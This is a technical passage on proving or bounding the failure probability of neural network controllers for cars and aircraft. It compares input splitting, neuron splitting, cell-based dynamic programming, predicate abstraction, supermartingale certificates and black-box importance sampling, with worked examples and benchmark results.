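The lower bound comes from the other side of CROWN's output. The lower formula, y ≥ 2x1, was a poor bound on the acceleration, but it is excellent for the failure probability. If g is below 4x1, then 2y is at least 4x1 and the car certainly fails. Averaging Φ(2x1 − 5) over x1 gives

μ ≥ 0.000096,

against a true value of 0.000108. The formula is bad where x1 is negative, but almost no failures happen there.

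Box-shaped cells also give a lower bound, although a weaker one at first. In the cell with g below 2 metres and x1 between 1/2 and 1, y is at least 1, so the car uses at least 2 metres and every scenario fails. This cell alone shows that μ is at least 0.000008.

An engineer who has only an upper bound can't tell whether the controller is bad or the analysis is loose. Here the lower bound is 0.000096 and the upper bound is 0.00052, so more computation cannot bring the upper bound below about one in ten thousand. Getting below that would require a different controller.

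### Splitting inputs: Boetius, Leue and Sutter

PV, a program built by Boetius and colleagues, divides a network's input space into cells. At each step it takes a batch of the most probable cells, since labelling these would move the probability bounds most. It computes CROWN bounds for the whole batch at once, removes the cells that are certainly safe or certainly unsafe, and splits each of the others in two.

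PV chooses the axis by trying each possible cut with interval arithmetic, which takes little compute, and keeping the one that looks most useful. For unbounded inputs, such as a normally distributed gap, it instead cuts at zero and then at points that keep doubling, until the part that stretches to infinity has too little probability to matter.

The paper proves that the bounds are valid at every stage. It also proves that they converge to the true probability if the program eventually cuts every axis and inputs exactly on the border have probability zero. The axis rule that works best in practice does not guarantee that every axis is eventually cut. Occasionally cutting along the longest axis instead does guarantee this, and it slows the program only slightly.

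An exact probability is generally harder to find than a yes-or-no answer, because it is like counting all the solutions of a logic puzzle rather than checking whether one exists.

The test closest to driving uses ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance networks for aircraft. They have five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. The researchers drew inputs uniformly from a given region and asked how often a network breaks a particular safety rule. They used a desktop computer without a graphics processor, and compared the bounds with exact values that an earlier tool, ProVe_SLR, had computed on more powerful hardware:

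| Network | Exact value (time needed) | PV's upper bound after 10 s / 1 min / 1 h | PV's lower bound after 10 s / 1 min / 1 h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 1.43% (8 h 46 min) | 2.92% / 2.26% / 1.75% | 0.17% / 0.61% / 1.12% |
| 4,9 | 0.15% (12 h 21 min) | 3.31% / 1.55% / 0.29% | 0.00% / 0.00% / 0.08% |
| 5,8 | 2.20% (4 h 35 min) | 4.13% / 3.10% / 2.57% | 0.90% / 1.55% / 1.97% |

For two of the networks, the upper bound after an hour is about a fifth above the exact value. For network 4,9, which breaks the rule least often, it is nearly twice the exact value, even though the absolute gap between its bounds is the smallest of the three. The toy controller's bound was also worse in relative terms when failures were rarer.

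The paper also compares PV with ε-ProVe, a sampling method that gives an upper bound with 99.9% confidence. On networks 4,3 and 5,8, PV's upper bound after 10 seconds was lower than ε-ProVe's after about a minute. On network 4,9, ε-ProVe did better in the short run, with an upper bound of 0.73% after 20 seconds against PV's 1.55% after a minute. In a longer list of 36 cases, PV was both faster and tighter in 13. So certainty does not always take extra time on networks of this size, but it did in most of these cases.

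In a second ACAS Xu test, PV estimated the effect of small random changes to two inputs on the advice. It took an average of 21 seconds per question, while an earlier tool, SpaceScanner, took 33 minutes on better hardware.

The remaining tests concern fairness, such as whether a network that predicts income from US census data gives men and women similar results. They are useful here because they show the effects of network size and number of inputs separately. With four inputs, going from 10 neurons to 10,000 hardly changed the run time, although the larger networks may not have had more complicated borders. Adding inputs clearly increased the run time, with PV taking under half an hour for seven inputs and more than an hour for eight, which have 2.4 billion possible combinations of values.

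The guarantee has one gap, because PV does not account for the computer's rounding errors when it adds up probabilities. Boetius and colleagues say one could extend the method to do so. The extension would matter more for a bound of one in a billion than for a bound of 2%.

### Splitting neurons: BaB-prob

The previous section showed that splitting on the sign of a neuron's input can settle questions that cutting the inputs never fully resolves. Boetius and colleagues thought this was promising for probabilities too, but noted that finding the probability of a region with slanted sides takes a lot of computation. A condition such as "x1 + x2 is negative" creates such a region because it cuts the square diagonally.

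*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) searches over branches, each defined by a list of sign conditions on neurons. Linear bound propagation gives a lower and an upper formula for the network's output and for every neuron on the list. The probability that all the resulting inequalities hold is a bound for that branch, and the sum over branches is a bound for the network. The search continues with the branch that has the widest gap between its two bounds.

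In the toy example, two neurons need splitting. Once the signs of z1 and z2 are known, y is 2x1, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 or 0, so nothing is left to approximate and both bounds equal the true value of 0.00011. The bounds also become exact for any other ReLU network once the sign of every neuron's input is known. A network has finitely many neurons, so the search must end, though the number of sign patterns can be enormous.

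An older method, PROVEN, uses the linear formulas without splitting, as in the bound of 0.0042 above. Wang and Tsiotras compared it with PV and two versions of their own program, BaB-prob. They tested whether a network keeps a given property with at least 95% probability when random noise is added to an input. The table shows how often PV and the better version of BaB-prob reached an answer within two minutes on benchmarks from the 2025 verification competition.

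| Benchmark | Inputs | PV (splits inputs) | BaB-prob (splits neurons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% | 48% |
| linearizenn | 4 | 100% | 95% |
| cersyve (control tasks) | 2–5 | 92% | 100% |
| safenlp (text) | 30 | 42% | 99.8% |
| relusplitter (handwritten digits) | 784 | 19% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 3,072 | 7% | 57% |

Splitting the input region works well with about five inputs but badly with hundreds, so splitting neurons is the better choice for images. PROVEN, which does no splitting, solved 10% of the ACAS Xu questions and none of the control tasks, so some kind of splitting is essential for controllers.

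The order of the splits also affects how many are needed. One version of BaB-prob starts with the first layer and works forward, which suits plain layered networks. The other starts with the neurons whose split should tighten the bounds on the output most. On convolutional networks, the usual kind for camera images, this second version needed up to a hundred times fewer splits than the first.

In theory, BaB-prob gives bounds that hold with certainty, but the exact probability of a slanted region takes too long to compute when there are many inputs. The experiments therefore use random sampling to estimate it, and nearly all of the answers hold with more than 99.99% confidence instead of certainty. Sampling plays a smaller part here than in a simulation test, because the proof about the network's behaviour still covers every input in a region and the samples are used only to estimate the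 region's probability. Each sample requires checking only a few inequalities, which takes much less computation than simulating a drive.

A modest number of draws is enough for a threshold of 95%, but it would not be enough for crash probabilities. If the region left over has a probability of one in a million, plain sampling again needs millions of draws to hit it even once.

Extreme inputs raise a similar issue. BaB-prob needs a bounded set of inputs, so for normally distributed noise it uses a region that contains nearly all of the probability, for example 99.7% in one experiment. A bound for the original distribution would have to count the missing 0.3% as possible failure. That makes little difference when the threshold is 5%, but it is nearly 30 times the failure probability of the toy controller.

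### Choosing better cuts: probabilistic hulls

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, returned to boxes and looked for better places to cut them. PV cuts a bounded cell in the middle. In the toy example, a single cut at g = 6 metres would let CROWN's constant prove every larger gap safe. A program that starts with gaps from 0 to 20 metres and always halves the undecided part would cut at 10, 5, 7.5 and 6.25 metres without reaching 6.

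Their program first runs the network on random points in the cell. If some are safe and others are not, it draws more points and keeps mainly those whose outputs lie close to the border. It then fits a regression tree, which divides the cell into boxes by a series of cuts, and uses these boxes as the new cells. CROWN checks each one. The safe and unsafe boxes are the "hulls" of the title. The program next divides the unknown box with the highest probability.

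The method uses the random points only to choose where to cut. A poor sample leads to poor cuts and a looser bound, but the bound is still valid because every label comes from CROWN.

In a test on nine ACAS Xu networks with normally distributed inputs, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". The gap between the two bounds was 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points after 47 to 386 seconds on a graphics processor. ProbStar, an earlier tool that works only for ReLU networks, left gaps of 4.6 to 12 points and took longer on every network, though it could run only on ordinary processors.

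These gaps are wide partly because the program stops analyzing any box with a probability below one in 100,000, and the probabilities of these boxes add up. A gap of 7.6 points requires at least 7,600 such boxes.

Sound bounds from different methods can be combined into a tighter range, an advantage that the paper does not highlight. For network 1-6, the new method puts the failure probability between 0 and 1.5%, and ProbStar puts it between 0.3% and 6.6%. Both ranges contain the true value, so it must lie between 0.3% and 1.5%. Combining two confidence bounds in this way loses some of the confidence.

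Li, Chen and colleagues report that plain branch and bound failed to finish within two hours on any of the nine networks. They cite PV as the source of the method, but the version they ran halves the longest side of each box, which is not the rule PV uses in its own experiments. PV's gaps of less than 0.7 points after an hour are for a different input distribution, so they don't show which program is better.

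The second benchmark is a controller for landing a rocket, with nine inputs and five layers of 20 neurons. It sets the main engine's power and angle and the side thrusters, and the rule requires it to act against a tilt. The gaps were 8, 23, 27 and 65 percentage points after 13 to 34 seconds, compared with 36 to 83 points for ProbStar. A gap of 65 points gives very little information about whether the controller is safe, even though the network is smaller than those of ACAS Xu. Longer runs would have narrowed the gap, because the program had stopped at a coarser limit of one in 1,000 per box. But according to the paper, a large number of inputs still hurts the method's performance in the worst case.

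### From a single decision to a drive

Only ACAS Xu, the rocket lander and the cersyve tasks involve control. The other benchmarks cover income prediction, images, text and similar problems, and none of the three papers reports a separate result for a driving network. The tests also involve failure rates of a few per cent, which are far from the probabilities that matter on roads.

More importantly, each of these tests covers only a single pass through a network. In the rocket lander test, the network must respond correctly to a tilt once, but the rocket does not have to land. The three programs cut the cells, bound the output and add up the probabilities, as in the procedure at the start of this section, but they leave out the repeated steps through a vehicle model.

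Nothing in the theory prevents adding up these scenarios. PV accepts any function that auto_LiRPA, a library for bound propagation, can handle, and α,β-CROWN uses the same library to bound a controller and a vehicle model together. For a planning problem, Li and colleagues already chain many time steps into one function and bound the total cost of a sequence of actions. An engineer could build a similar function that takes a scenario and returns the smallest gap during the drive, then use PV to bound the probability that this gap is too small. For the 55-step cruise control problem, that function would contain 55 copies of the controller.

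## The case for proof when other traffic is random at every step

Adding up cells of scenarios works when all the randomness is settled before the drive starts. In traffic, new randomness enters at every step, because the driver in front may brake at any second. Including all those choices in the scenario would add 55 random numbers to the 55-step cruise control problem, far too many to cut into cells.

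A yes-or-no reachability test avoids this by allowing every possible disturbance at every step. But as Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, the test flags a state as reachable without specifying how likely the system is to reach it. A single very unlikely sequence of events is therefore enough to make the whole system count as unsafe.

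In a simple example, one car follows another, and the only state variable is the gap between them in metres. A gap below 10 is a failure. Each second, the car in front brakes with probability 0.1. Below 25 metres, the controller eases off, so the gap grows by 5 metres, or shrinks by 5 if the car in front brakes. At 25 metres or more, it holds the car's speed, so the gap stays the same, or shrinks by 15 if the car in front brakes. All drives start with a gap between 10 and 40 metres.

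Four brakings in a row reduce a starting gap of 39 metres to 24, 19, 14 and then 9 metres. Every starting gap can lead to a failure within four seconds, so a reachability test can't show that any of them is safe. Yet when the starting gap is above 35 metres, the probability of failure in that time is only 0.001.

### Working backward from the failure

That figure comes from *dynamic programming*, which starts at the end of the drive. Let P_k(x) be the probability of failing within the next k steps from state x. With no steps left, P_0(x) is 1 if x is a failure and 0 if it is not. For any other number of steps, P_k(x) is still 1 in a failure state, and elsewhere

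P_{k+1}(x) = E[P_k(x′)],

where x′ is the random next state and E is the average over it. Each calculation averages over one step's randomness, so a longer drive takes more time but adds no dimensions.

The formula assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and on noise drawn independently at each step. If a driver who has just braked is likely to brake again, the state has to include whether the driver braked a second ago. The assumed probabilities also have to be right, and the calculation provides no way to check them.

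A continuous state has infinitely many values, so a computer can't store P_k(x) for each of them. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) shows that the two main families of methods, cells and certificate functions, both give upper bounds on the result of this same calculation.

### Assuming the worst in each cell

Katz and colleagues divide the states into cells. For each cell c, a neural network verifier lists the set A(c) of actions that the network might choose somewhere in the cell. The bound P(c) on the failure probability then assumes the worst of them:

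P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σ_{c′} T(c′ | c, a) P(c′).

T(c′ | c, a) is the probability of moving from c to c′ after action a. But different points in c may lead to different cells, so this too needs a worst case. Suppose the action has a finite number of random outcomes with probabilities p_1, p_2 and so on, and C_i is the set of cells that outcome i can reach from anywhere in c. All of p_i goes to the cell in C_i with the highest bound:

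T(c′ | c, a) = the sum of p_i over every outcome i whose worst cell is c′.

Any cell that overlaps the failure set gets P = 1. The result is an upper bound because the calculation assumes behavior at least as bad as the system's real behavior from every point in a cell.

The braking example can be divided into three cells, with gaps of 10–20, 20–30 and 30–40 metres. The verifier finds that the network always eases off in the first cell and always holds its speed in the third. In the middle cell, the network may do either.

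With one second left, if the car ahead brakes, the first cell leaves 5–15 metres. That range overlaps the failure set, so the bound is 0.1. In the middle cell, easing off is harmless, but holding speed also leaves 5–15 metres if the car ahead brakes, so the bound is again 0.1. In the third cell, 15–25 metres remain if the car ahead brakes, so the bound is 0.

With two seconds left, the worst action in the middle cell is still to hold speed. The car stays in that cell with probability 0.9, where the bound is 0.1, and fails with probability 0.1, so the new bound is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. The bound for the first cell is also 0.19. For the third cell, only a braking event contributes to the bound, which is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

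| Gap (m) | Bound, 1 s left | Highest true value, 1 s left | Bound, 2 s left | Highest true value, 2 s left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.1 |
| 20–30 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 30–40 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

The bound for the middle cell is 19 times too high because the network takes two different actions within that cell. It holds its speed only at gaps of 25 metres or more, where a single braking still leaves at least 10 metres. In the first cell, only gaps below 15 metres can lead to failure at the next braking, but the calculation treats every gap in the cell as if it could.

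To turn such a table into a bound on μ, we weight each cell's bound by the probability of starting there. If all starting gaps are equally likely, the bound for two seconds is 0.13, against a true value of 0.02. Cutting each cell in half gives exactly 0.02. (It works out so neatly only because every movement is a multiple of 5 metres.)

### Where to cut

Katz and colleagues cut cells at two stages. Before the dynamic programming, they start with one cell that covers everything and keep cutting any cell where the network could output more than one action, until the cells reach a minimum size. Verifier calls are slow, so the program first runs the network at the corners of a cell. If two corners give different actions, the program can cut the cell without calling the verifier, and it cuts only along the axes where neighbouring corners give different actions. This took 11 minutes on their full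 problem, compared with an estimated four and a half hours for a uniform grid.

In the second stage, during the dynamic programming, the program cuts a cell if a single random outcome could lead from it to cells with very different bounds. For example, braking in the 10–20 metre cell leads either to a failure or to a gap of almost 15 metres.

### The aircraft results

Katz and colleagues tested the method on aircraft rather than cars. Their networks advise a pilot to climb, descend or carry on when another aircraft approaches. They are loosely based on the vertical logic of ACAS X, the family of collision avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. A failure is a near mid-air collision, in which the two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

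Each network has four inputs (the relative altitude, the two vertical speeds and the time until the aircraft are horizontally close) and five hidden layers of 25 neurons. There is one network for each of the nine possible previous advisories, so the state includes the previous advisory. Every second, the other aircraft accelerates upward, downward or not at all, with equal probability. The pilot responds to an advisory one second late and moves in the wrong direction 20% of the time.

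The researchers first fixed the other aircraft's descent at 90 feet per second. The table gives the bound for the worst state 40 seconds before the encounter:

| Cuts during the dynamic programming | Cells | Time | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 million | 3 minutes | 1.0 |
| Coarse | 2.3 million | 9 minutes | 0.372 |
| Fine | 8.9 million | 26 minutes | 0.0305 |
| Fine, with extra cuts where the choice of action matters | 12 million | 106 minutes | 0.0268 |

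The bound in the first row is vacuous, even though the program had already separated the network's actions as far as the minimum cell size allowed. Nearly all the improvement came from the second stage of cutting. A uniform grid of the smallest cells would have needed 236 million cells.

For the full problem, the calculation ran for about 10 days on nine processor cores. It proved that the probability of a near collision is below 0.0605 from every state 40 seconds ahead, and below 0.0473 if both aircraft start in level flight. In level flight, the bound was close to the results of 1,000 simulations per starting point and never fell below them. Using the method, the team also found a programming error in how it had generated its networks, which it says would have been easy to overlook.

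Katz and colleagues name autonomous driving as a future application, though they do not expect the method to scale to controllers that take images.

Their equations require a finite number of random outcomes, but similar methods exist for continuous noise. *Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) considers a robot with linear dynamics and normally distributed noise. For each pair of cells, a solver searches for a point in the first cell from which the probability of landing in the second is at least q. If no such point exists, q is an upper bound on the probability of that transition.

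Adding up such bounds can overcount, because the worst points for two different destinations may be far apart. The cell method that Laurenti and Lahijanian analyse also keeps a lower limit for each transition and requires the probabilities to add up to 1. The worst case is then easy to find by ranking the cells by danger and giving the most dangerous ones as much probability as the limits allow.

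### Groups of states refined by counterexamples

*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) groups states by *predicates* instead of cutting boxes. Predicates are linear conditions such as "the gap is below 15 metres", and states that satisfy the same predicates form one group. A group can make a transition if at least one state in it can.

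The program starts with one predicate, whether the state is a failure. Suppose the braking example starts at 35 metres. The non-failure group includes gaps from which the next braking causes a failure, so the coarse model allows a failure in the first second. The program checks this possible failure, called a *counterexample*, against the real system. No drive from 35 metres fails that soon, so the program adds the predicate "the gap is below 15 metres" and repeats the computation.

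A counterexample may also include an action the network wouldn't take. For example, a car that held its speed at 20 metres would fail at the next braking, but this network slows down there. The program then adds a predicate that approximates the border between the two actions. Finally, each path in a set may be possible even though no single starting state allows them all, in which case their probabilities can't be added together.

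The highest failure probability in the current grouping is an upper bound, and the total probability of paths confirmed in the real system is a lower bound. The method has no time limit on the drive. It also allows events with no known probability and uses the worst case for them, so a traffic model could specify how often a driver brakes but leave open how hard.

None of the tests involves vehicle dynamics. In Blocksworld, blocks may fall onto a table, and it counts as a failure if too many are on the table. In Puzzle, tiles may slide into forbidden positions, and in Transport, a truck carrying more than one package may drop one. The networks have two hidden layers of 16 to 64 neurons.

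With a 12-hour limit, Vinzent and colleagues completed 16 of 32 cases. In six of these, both bounds were informative, such as 0.17 to 0.19 or 0.27 to 0.30. In the other ten, the lower bound was at least 0.95, which shows that the controller itself is bad. Ten of the unfinished cases, including all four from Transport, had bounds of 0.1 and 1. Existing probabilistic model checkers, which do not treat neural networks specially, solved only one case.

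All of these are high failure rates, and the search stops once the bounds are within 0.05 of each other. The states are also whole numbers, so a driving model would need rounded gaps and speeds. Vinzent and colleagues list continuous states as future work.

### Supermartingale certificates

The third method looks for a function V that assigns a danger score to every state. V must never be negative, must be at least 1 on every failure state, and must not rise on average from one step to the next:

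E[V(x′)] ≤ V(x) for every state x that is not a failure.

The scores along a drive then form a *supermartingale*, a random sequence that on average stays level or falls. If such a V exists, the failure probability from a starting state x0 is at most V(x0).

To see why, stop each drive at its first failure. After any number of steps t, the average score is at most V(x0). Drives that have failed score at least 1 and the others at least 0, so the average score is at least the fraction of drives that have failed. Hence

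P(failure by step t) ≤ E[V(x_t)] ≤ V(x0).

This holds for every t, so one function covers a drive of any length.

This requirement is too strict for the braking example. On an endless drive, the car in front will eventually brake several times in a row, so a failure is certain and V would have to be at least 1 everywhere. One remedy is to let the average score rise by up to c per step, which bounds the failure probability by V(x0) + cH for a drive of H steps.

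For example, let the score V be 1 for a failure, 0.1 for gaps of 10–15 metres and 0 for all other gaps. The average score rises by at most 0.01 per second. Over four seconds, the bound for a start above 35 metres is 0 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, which is 40 times the true value of 0.001. The formula adds 0.01 every second, even when the gap is too long for the next braking to raise the score.

In practice, V is a second neural network, and a verifier has to check the conditions over each cell. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti, 2022) uses CROWN to bound V between linear formulas in each cell. It also bounds the score after one step with a linear formula in the state and the noise, which is easy to average. It splits cells further where the bounds are too loose.

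Their test on a nonlinear model of vehicle dynamics is the closest any of this work comes to driving. They proved that the probability of safety is at least 87%, so the probability of failure is at most 13%. The standard method, which uses polynomials for V, either proved a lower bound of 0% on the probability of safety or ran out of computing resources.

Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, reached much smaller failure probabilities. They avoid the allowance c by ending the drive when the system reaches a goal, and require the average score to fall until then. Their program trains V and gives it to a verifier, which either proves the conditions or returns points where they fail. The program then uses those points in the next round of training.

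Their verifier computes the average next score at the centre of a cell and adds a margin for the rest of the cell. The margin is proportional to the steepest possible slope of V. Proving a failure probability of one in a million requires V to be a million times higher on failure states than at the start, which makes it very steep. Badings and colleagues therefore train the logarithm of V, which only has to rise by 13.8. In one example with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, this allows cells more than 60 times as wide.

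On all four test systems with two state variables, the program proved that the controller reaches its goal without a failure with probability at least 99.9999%, taking one to three minutes on average. With the older form of certificate and the paper's tighter limit on the slope, it proved 99.99% on one system, 99% on another, 90% on a third and no bound on the fourth. With the new certificate, it proved 99.9999% on one system with three variables and 99.99% on another. With four variables, it proved 99.99% within 90 minutes in only five of ten attempts.

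These figures apply only to the controller after training, which may differ from the one the engineer wanted to check because the training also changes the controller. A manufacturer could use this method to build a certified controller, but it doesn't directly bound the failure probability of an existing one.

Later work applies certificates to systems in which noise acts continuously instead of once per step. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) covers learning a certificate for a given controller and, as a separate task, learning a controller and its certificate together.

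### How the three methods compare

| | Worst case per cell (Katz and colleagues) | Predicates (Vinzent and colleagues) | Certificate (Badings and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Finite number of outcomes | Finite number of outcomes, plus events of unknown probability | Continuous but bounded noise |
| State variables in tests | Four, plus the previous advisory | Whole numbers only | Two or three, sometimes four |
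| Length of drive | Up to 40 seconds | Unlimited | Until the goal |
| Controller | Fixed | Fixed | Changed during training |
| Lowest upper bound on failure | 0.0605 (full problem) | 0.19 | 0.000001 |

The last row can't be used to rank the methods, because the systems' true failure probabilities differ widely. Laurenti and Lahijanian compared cells and certificates on the same problem, in which a number takes ten random steps and must stay between −1 and 1. The true failure probability is 1.2%. A grid of 100 cells gave an upper bound of 2.5%, and a grid of 20 cells gave 25%. The best polynomial certificate gave 16%, and a neural certificate gave 20%.

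They also prove that the cell bound approaches the true value as the cells shrink. Certificates that use the allowance c have no such guarantee, because c is the largest rise anywhere and the formula adds it at every step. However, a certificate may need only one optimisation, while the cell method solves a small problem for every cell at every step.

Both approaches need much more computation as the number of state variables grows, since the work of proving that a neural certificate is valid also increases exponentially. Adaptive cutting can greatly reduce the computation, as it did for the aircraft, but each extra vehicle in the traffic model adds at least two state variables, a position and a speed.

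## The case for learning an outer failure set from simulation

The methods described so far need the controller's weights and a vehicle model written as formulas. A team testing someone else's driving software may have neither. *Deep-PrAE* (deep probabilistic accelerated evaluation), a method from Arief and colleagues, needs only a simulator. It treats the car and the traffic as a black box that takes in a scenario and returns "safe" or "failure". It uses a few thousand of these results to learn a region meant to contain every failure, then estimates the probability that a scenario falls in that region. The group extended the method in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021), and *Operations Research* later published a revised version.

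An approximate failure set is not hard to learn from simulated drives. But *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* (Arief, 2025) points out that in practice we may not know whether the set is accurate, and that a sampler that misses some failures can underestimate the failure probability without any warning. Deep-PrAE therefore errs toward overestimating it.

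### Enclosing failures that nobody has seen

No finite number of simulations can enclose an arbitrary set, so the method needs an assumption about the set's shape. Write x ≤ x′ if no component of scenario x is larger than the same component of x′. The failure set S is *orthogonally monotone* if

x ∈ S and x ≤ x′ together imply x′ ∈ S.

If larger numbers mean harsher conditions, and making a failed scenario harsher in any respect never prevents the failure, then making a safe scenario milder never causes one. A single safe run therefore shows that every scenario that is no harsher in any respect is also safe.

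In an example small enough to work by hand, let x1 be how hard the car in front brakes and x2 how far the starting gap falls short of normal. Each follows the right half of a standard bell curve, so mild values are common and extreme ones rare. The car fails if x1 + x2 is at least 5.5, but the testers don't know this rule. The true failure probability μ is 0.00020.

1. **Label.** The testers simulate scenarios spread widely enough that some of them fail, and label each one. Suppose the harshest safe runs are (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1).
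2. **Build the hull.** Each safe run clears every scenario that is no harsher in either respect. Together, the cleared boxes form the *monotone hull* H of the safe runs. Its outer edge is a staircase, and the notches in it reach down to the line x1 + x2 = 4.
3. **Train a classifier.** A small ReLU network g learns from all the runs, safe and failed, to give each scenario a score between 0 and 1. Suppose the score increases with x1 + x2 and reaches 1/2 at 5.2. The region with scores above 1/2 is then close to the truth, but the testers have no way of knowing that.
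4. **Move the threshold.** They replace 1/2 by the highest threshold κ at which the region g(x) ≥ κ still covers everything outside the hull. In the example, this moves the border from 5.2 to 4.

The final region contains every failure. To see why, suppose some failure y lay inside the hull H. Then y ≤ x for some safe run x, so by monotonicity x would also be a failure, but the simulator labelled it safe. The failure set S therefore lies entirely outside H, and the classifier's region covers everything outside H.

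The argument holds however good the classifier is and whichever scenarios the testers simulated. In one experiment, in an appendix to *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling*, the classifier was right only about 77% of the time before the threshold moved. A poor classifier makes the region larger than necessary and the bound looser, but it cannot leave a failure outside the region. The threshold does not always go down. In an illustration by Arief and colleagues, it ends at 0.68 because the region above 1/2 was already larger than it had to be.

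In the example, the final region has a probability of 0.0093, 46 times the true μ. Most of the excess comes from the small number of safe runs. With nine safe runs, half a unit apart along the same line, the notches would reach down only to 4.5 and the bound would fall to 0.0029.

The same idea also gives a lower bound on μ. If x fails, monotonicity implies that every harsher scenario fails too, so the failed runs have their own hull, which lies inside S. Raising the threshold until the classifier's region fits inside this hull makes the region an inner approximation of S, so its probability is at most μ.

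### The threshold step is itself a verification problem

The fourth step looks like tuning, but it requires a proof. The threshold is

κ = the smallest value of g(x) over all x outside the hull,

and finding the smallest output of a neural network over a region is exactly what the verifiers in the earlier sections do. Arief and colleagues write it as a mixed-integer program, the kind of exact search that gives every ReLU an on/off switch. So a method that treats the car as a black box still verifies a network. It verifies the classifier that the testers trained themselves, which can be as small as they like. One of their experiments used four hidden layers with 8, 8, 4 and 2 neurons, tiny next to a driving policy.

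An exact solver isn't necessary. A CROWN lower bound on g outside the hull would also work, because a threshold that is too low only enlarges the region. A threshold that is too high is dangerous, because the region may then leave out scenarios outside the hull, which were never cleared. This can happen if a solver runs out of time and the testers use the lowest score it has found so far, since the true minimum may be lower. It can also happen if they use the lowest score from many random points.

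### Dominating points

The testers now have a region but no formula for its probability, so they estimate it by importance sampling. This second stage needs no simulated drives, because evaluating the classifier is enough to decide whether a sampled scenario lies in the region.

Suppose the scenario variables are independent standard normal numbers. The most likely point of a region is then the one nearest the origin. Call it a. Drawing samples from a bell curve centred on a makes visits to the region common, and the weight

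L(x) = exp(−a·x + |a|²/2)

corrects for the change of distribution. Now consider the points on the far side of a, meaning those with a·x ≥ |a|². Every one of them has a weight of at most exp(−|a|²/2). With that ceiling, no rare draw can arrive with a huge weight and upset the average.

In the two-variable example, the nearest point is (2, 2), and the whole region lies on its far side. Using half bell curves multiplies the weights by 4 and changes nothing else. Estimating the region's probability with a typical error of 10% takes about 320 draws, compared with about 10,600 for plain sampling.

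A region with several bulges needs several such points. A set of *dominating points* is complete when every point of the region lies on the far side of at least one of them. The sampler then draws from a mixture of bell curves, one centred on each dominating point. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Safety-Critical Systems* (Lam, 2021) uses a mixed-integer solver to find these points one at a time, starting with the most likely point where g(x) ≥ κ. The program removes everything on the far side of that point and runs the solver again on the rest, repeating until none of the region is left. Each on/off pattern of the neurons gives one convex piece of the region, and each piece contributes at most one dominating point, so the search must end.

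The method needs a classifier because of this search. The testers could skip the classifier and directly estimate the probability of everything outside the hull, an approach called the *lazy learner*. In the example, this gives a bound of 0.0036, which is better than the classifier's 0.0093. The lazy learner's bound is always at least as good, because the classifier's region contains everything outside the hull. But random safe runs leave a staircase-shaped boundary with notches of all depths, which a classifier would smooth out, and many of these notches need their own dominating point. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling* proves that the number of dominating points can be arbitrarily large even when the true failure set needs only one.

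### What the relaxed efficiency certificate promises

In the group's terms, an estimator of a rare probability μ has an *efficiency certificate* if its error stays within a fraction ε of μ except with probability δ, while the number of samples grows no faster than some power of log(1/μ). If μ falls from one in a million to 4.1×10^-24, log(1/μ) rises only from 14 to 54, whereas 1/μ, which determines how many samples plain simulation needs, rises by a factor of more than 10^17.

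Nobody can promise this for a black box whose failure set is unknown. The *upper-bound relaxed efficiency certificate* keeps only the half that concerns safety:

P(μ̂ − μ < −εμ) ≤ δ,

where μ̂ is the estimate. It may be far too high, but it is rarely much too low.

The proof combines the two stages. Let μ̄ be the probability of the learned region. The estimate averages out to μ̄, and μ̄ is at least μ because the region contains every failure. If μ̂ falls below (1 − ε)μ, it therefore also falls below (1 − ε)μ̄, which means that it has missed its own average by more than a fraction ε. Let V be the variance of one weighted draw divided by μ̄². Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean, puts the chance of such a miss at no more than V/(nε²) for n draws. So

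n ≥ V/(δε²)

draws are enough, and the ceiling on the weights keeps V from growing quickly as failures become rarer.

V is about 3.2 in the two-variable example. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires 6,400 draws, after which μ is at most μ̂/0.9 with 95% confidence. The result is therefore a statistical upper confidence bound, despite the word "certificate". Chance affects the result less than it does when counting crashes, because it affects only the estimate of the region's probability, and extra draws take little compute because they need no simulated drives.

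One could in principle remove the luck altogether by using PV or BaB-prob, which bound probabilities by splitting inputs or neurons, to bound the probability that g(x) ≥ κ. They could do this because the classifier is an ordinary ReLU network. This looks easy with two or three scenario variables but would be much harder with 15. The certificate would still depend on monotonicity.

### Tests against known answers

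The smallest test has two variables and a parameter γ that makes failures rarer as it increases. At γ = 1.8, Arief and colleagues put μ at 4.1×10^-24. A computer running a billion plain simulations a second would take nearly eight million years, on average, to produce its first failure. Lam reports that the cross-entropy method, which gradually shifts its sampling distribution towards failures, gave an estimate that looked precise but was too low when it used a single bell curve. It was accurate with two bell curves. A modified version of Deep-PrAE found enough dominating points and was also accurate.

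A probability that small is hard to interpret. It corresponds to an event about ten standard deviations from the mean, and no traffic recording could show whether the bell curve still holds that far out. Lam's reservations about the whole approach include errors in the model of the tail and the question of how to interpret a rare-event probability at all.

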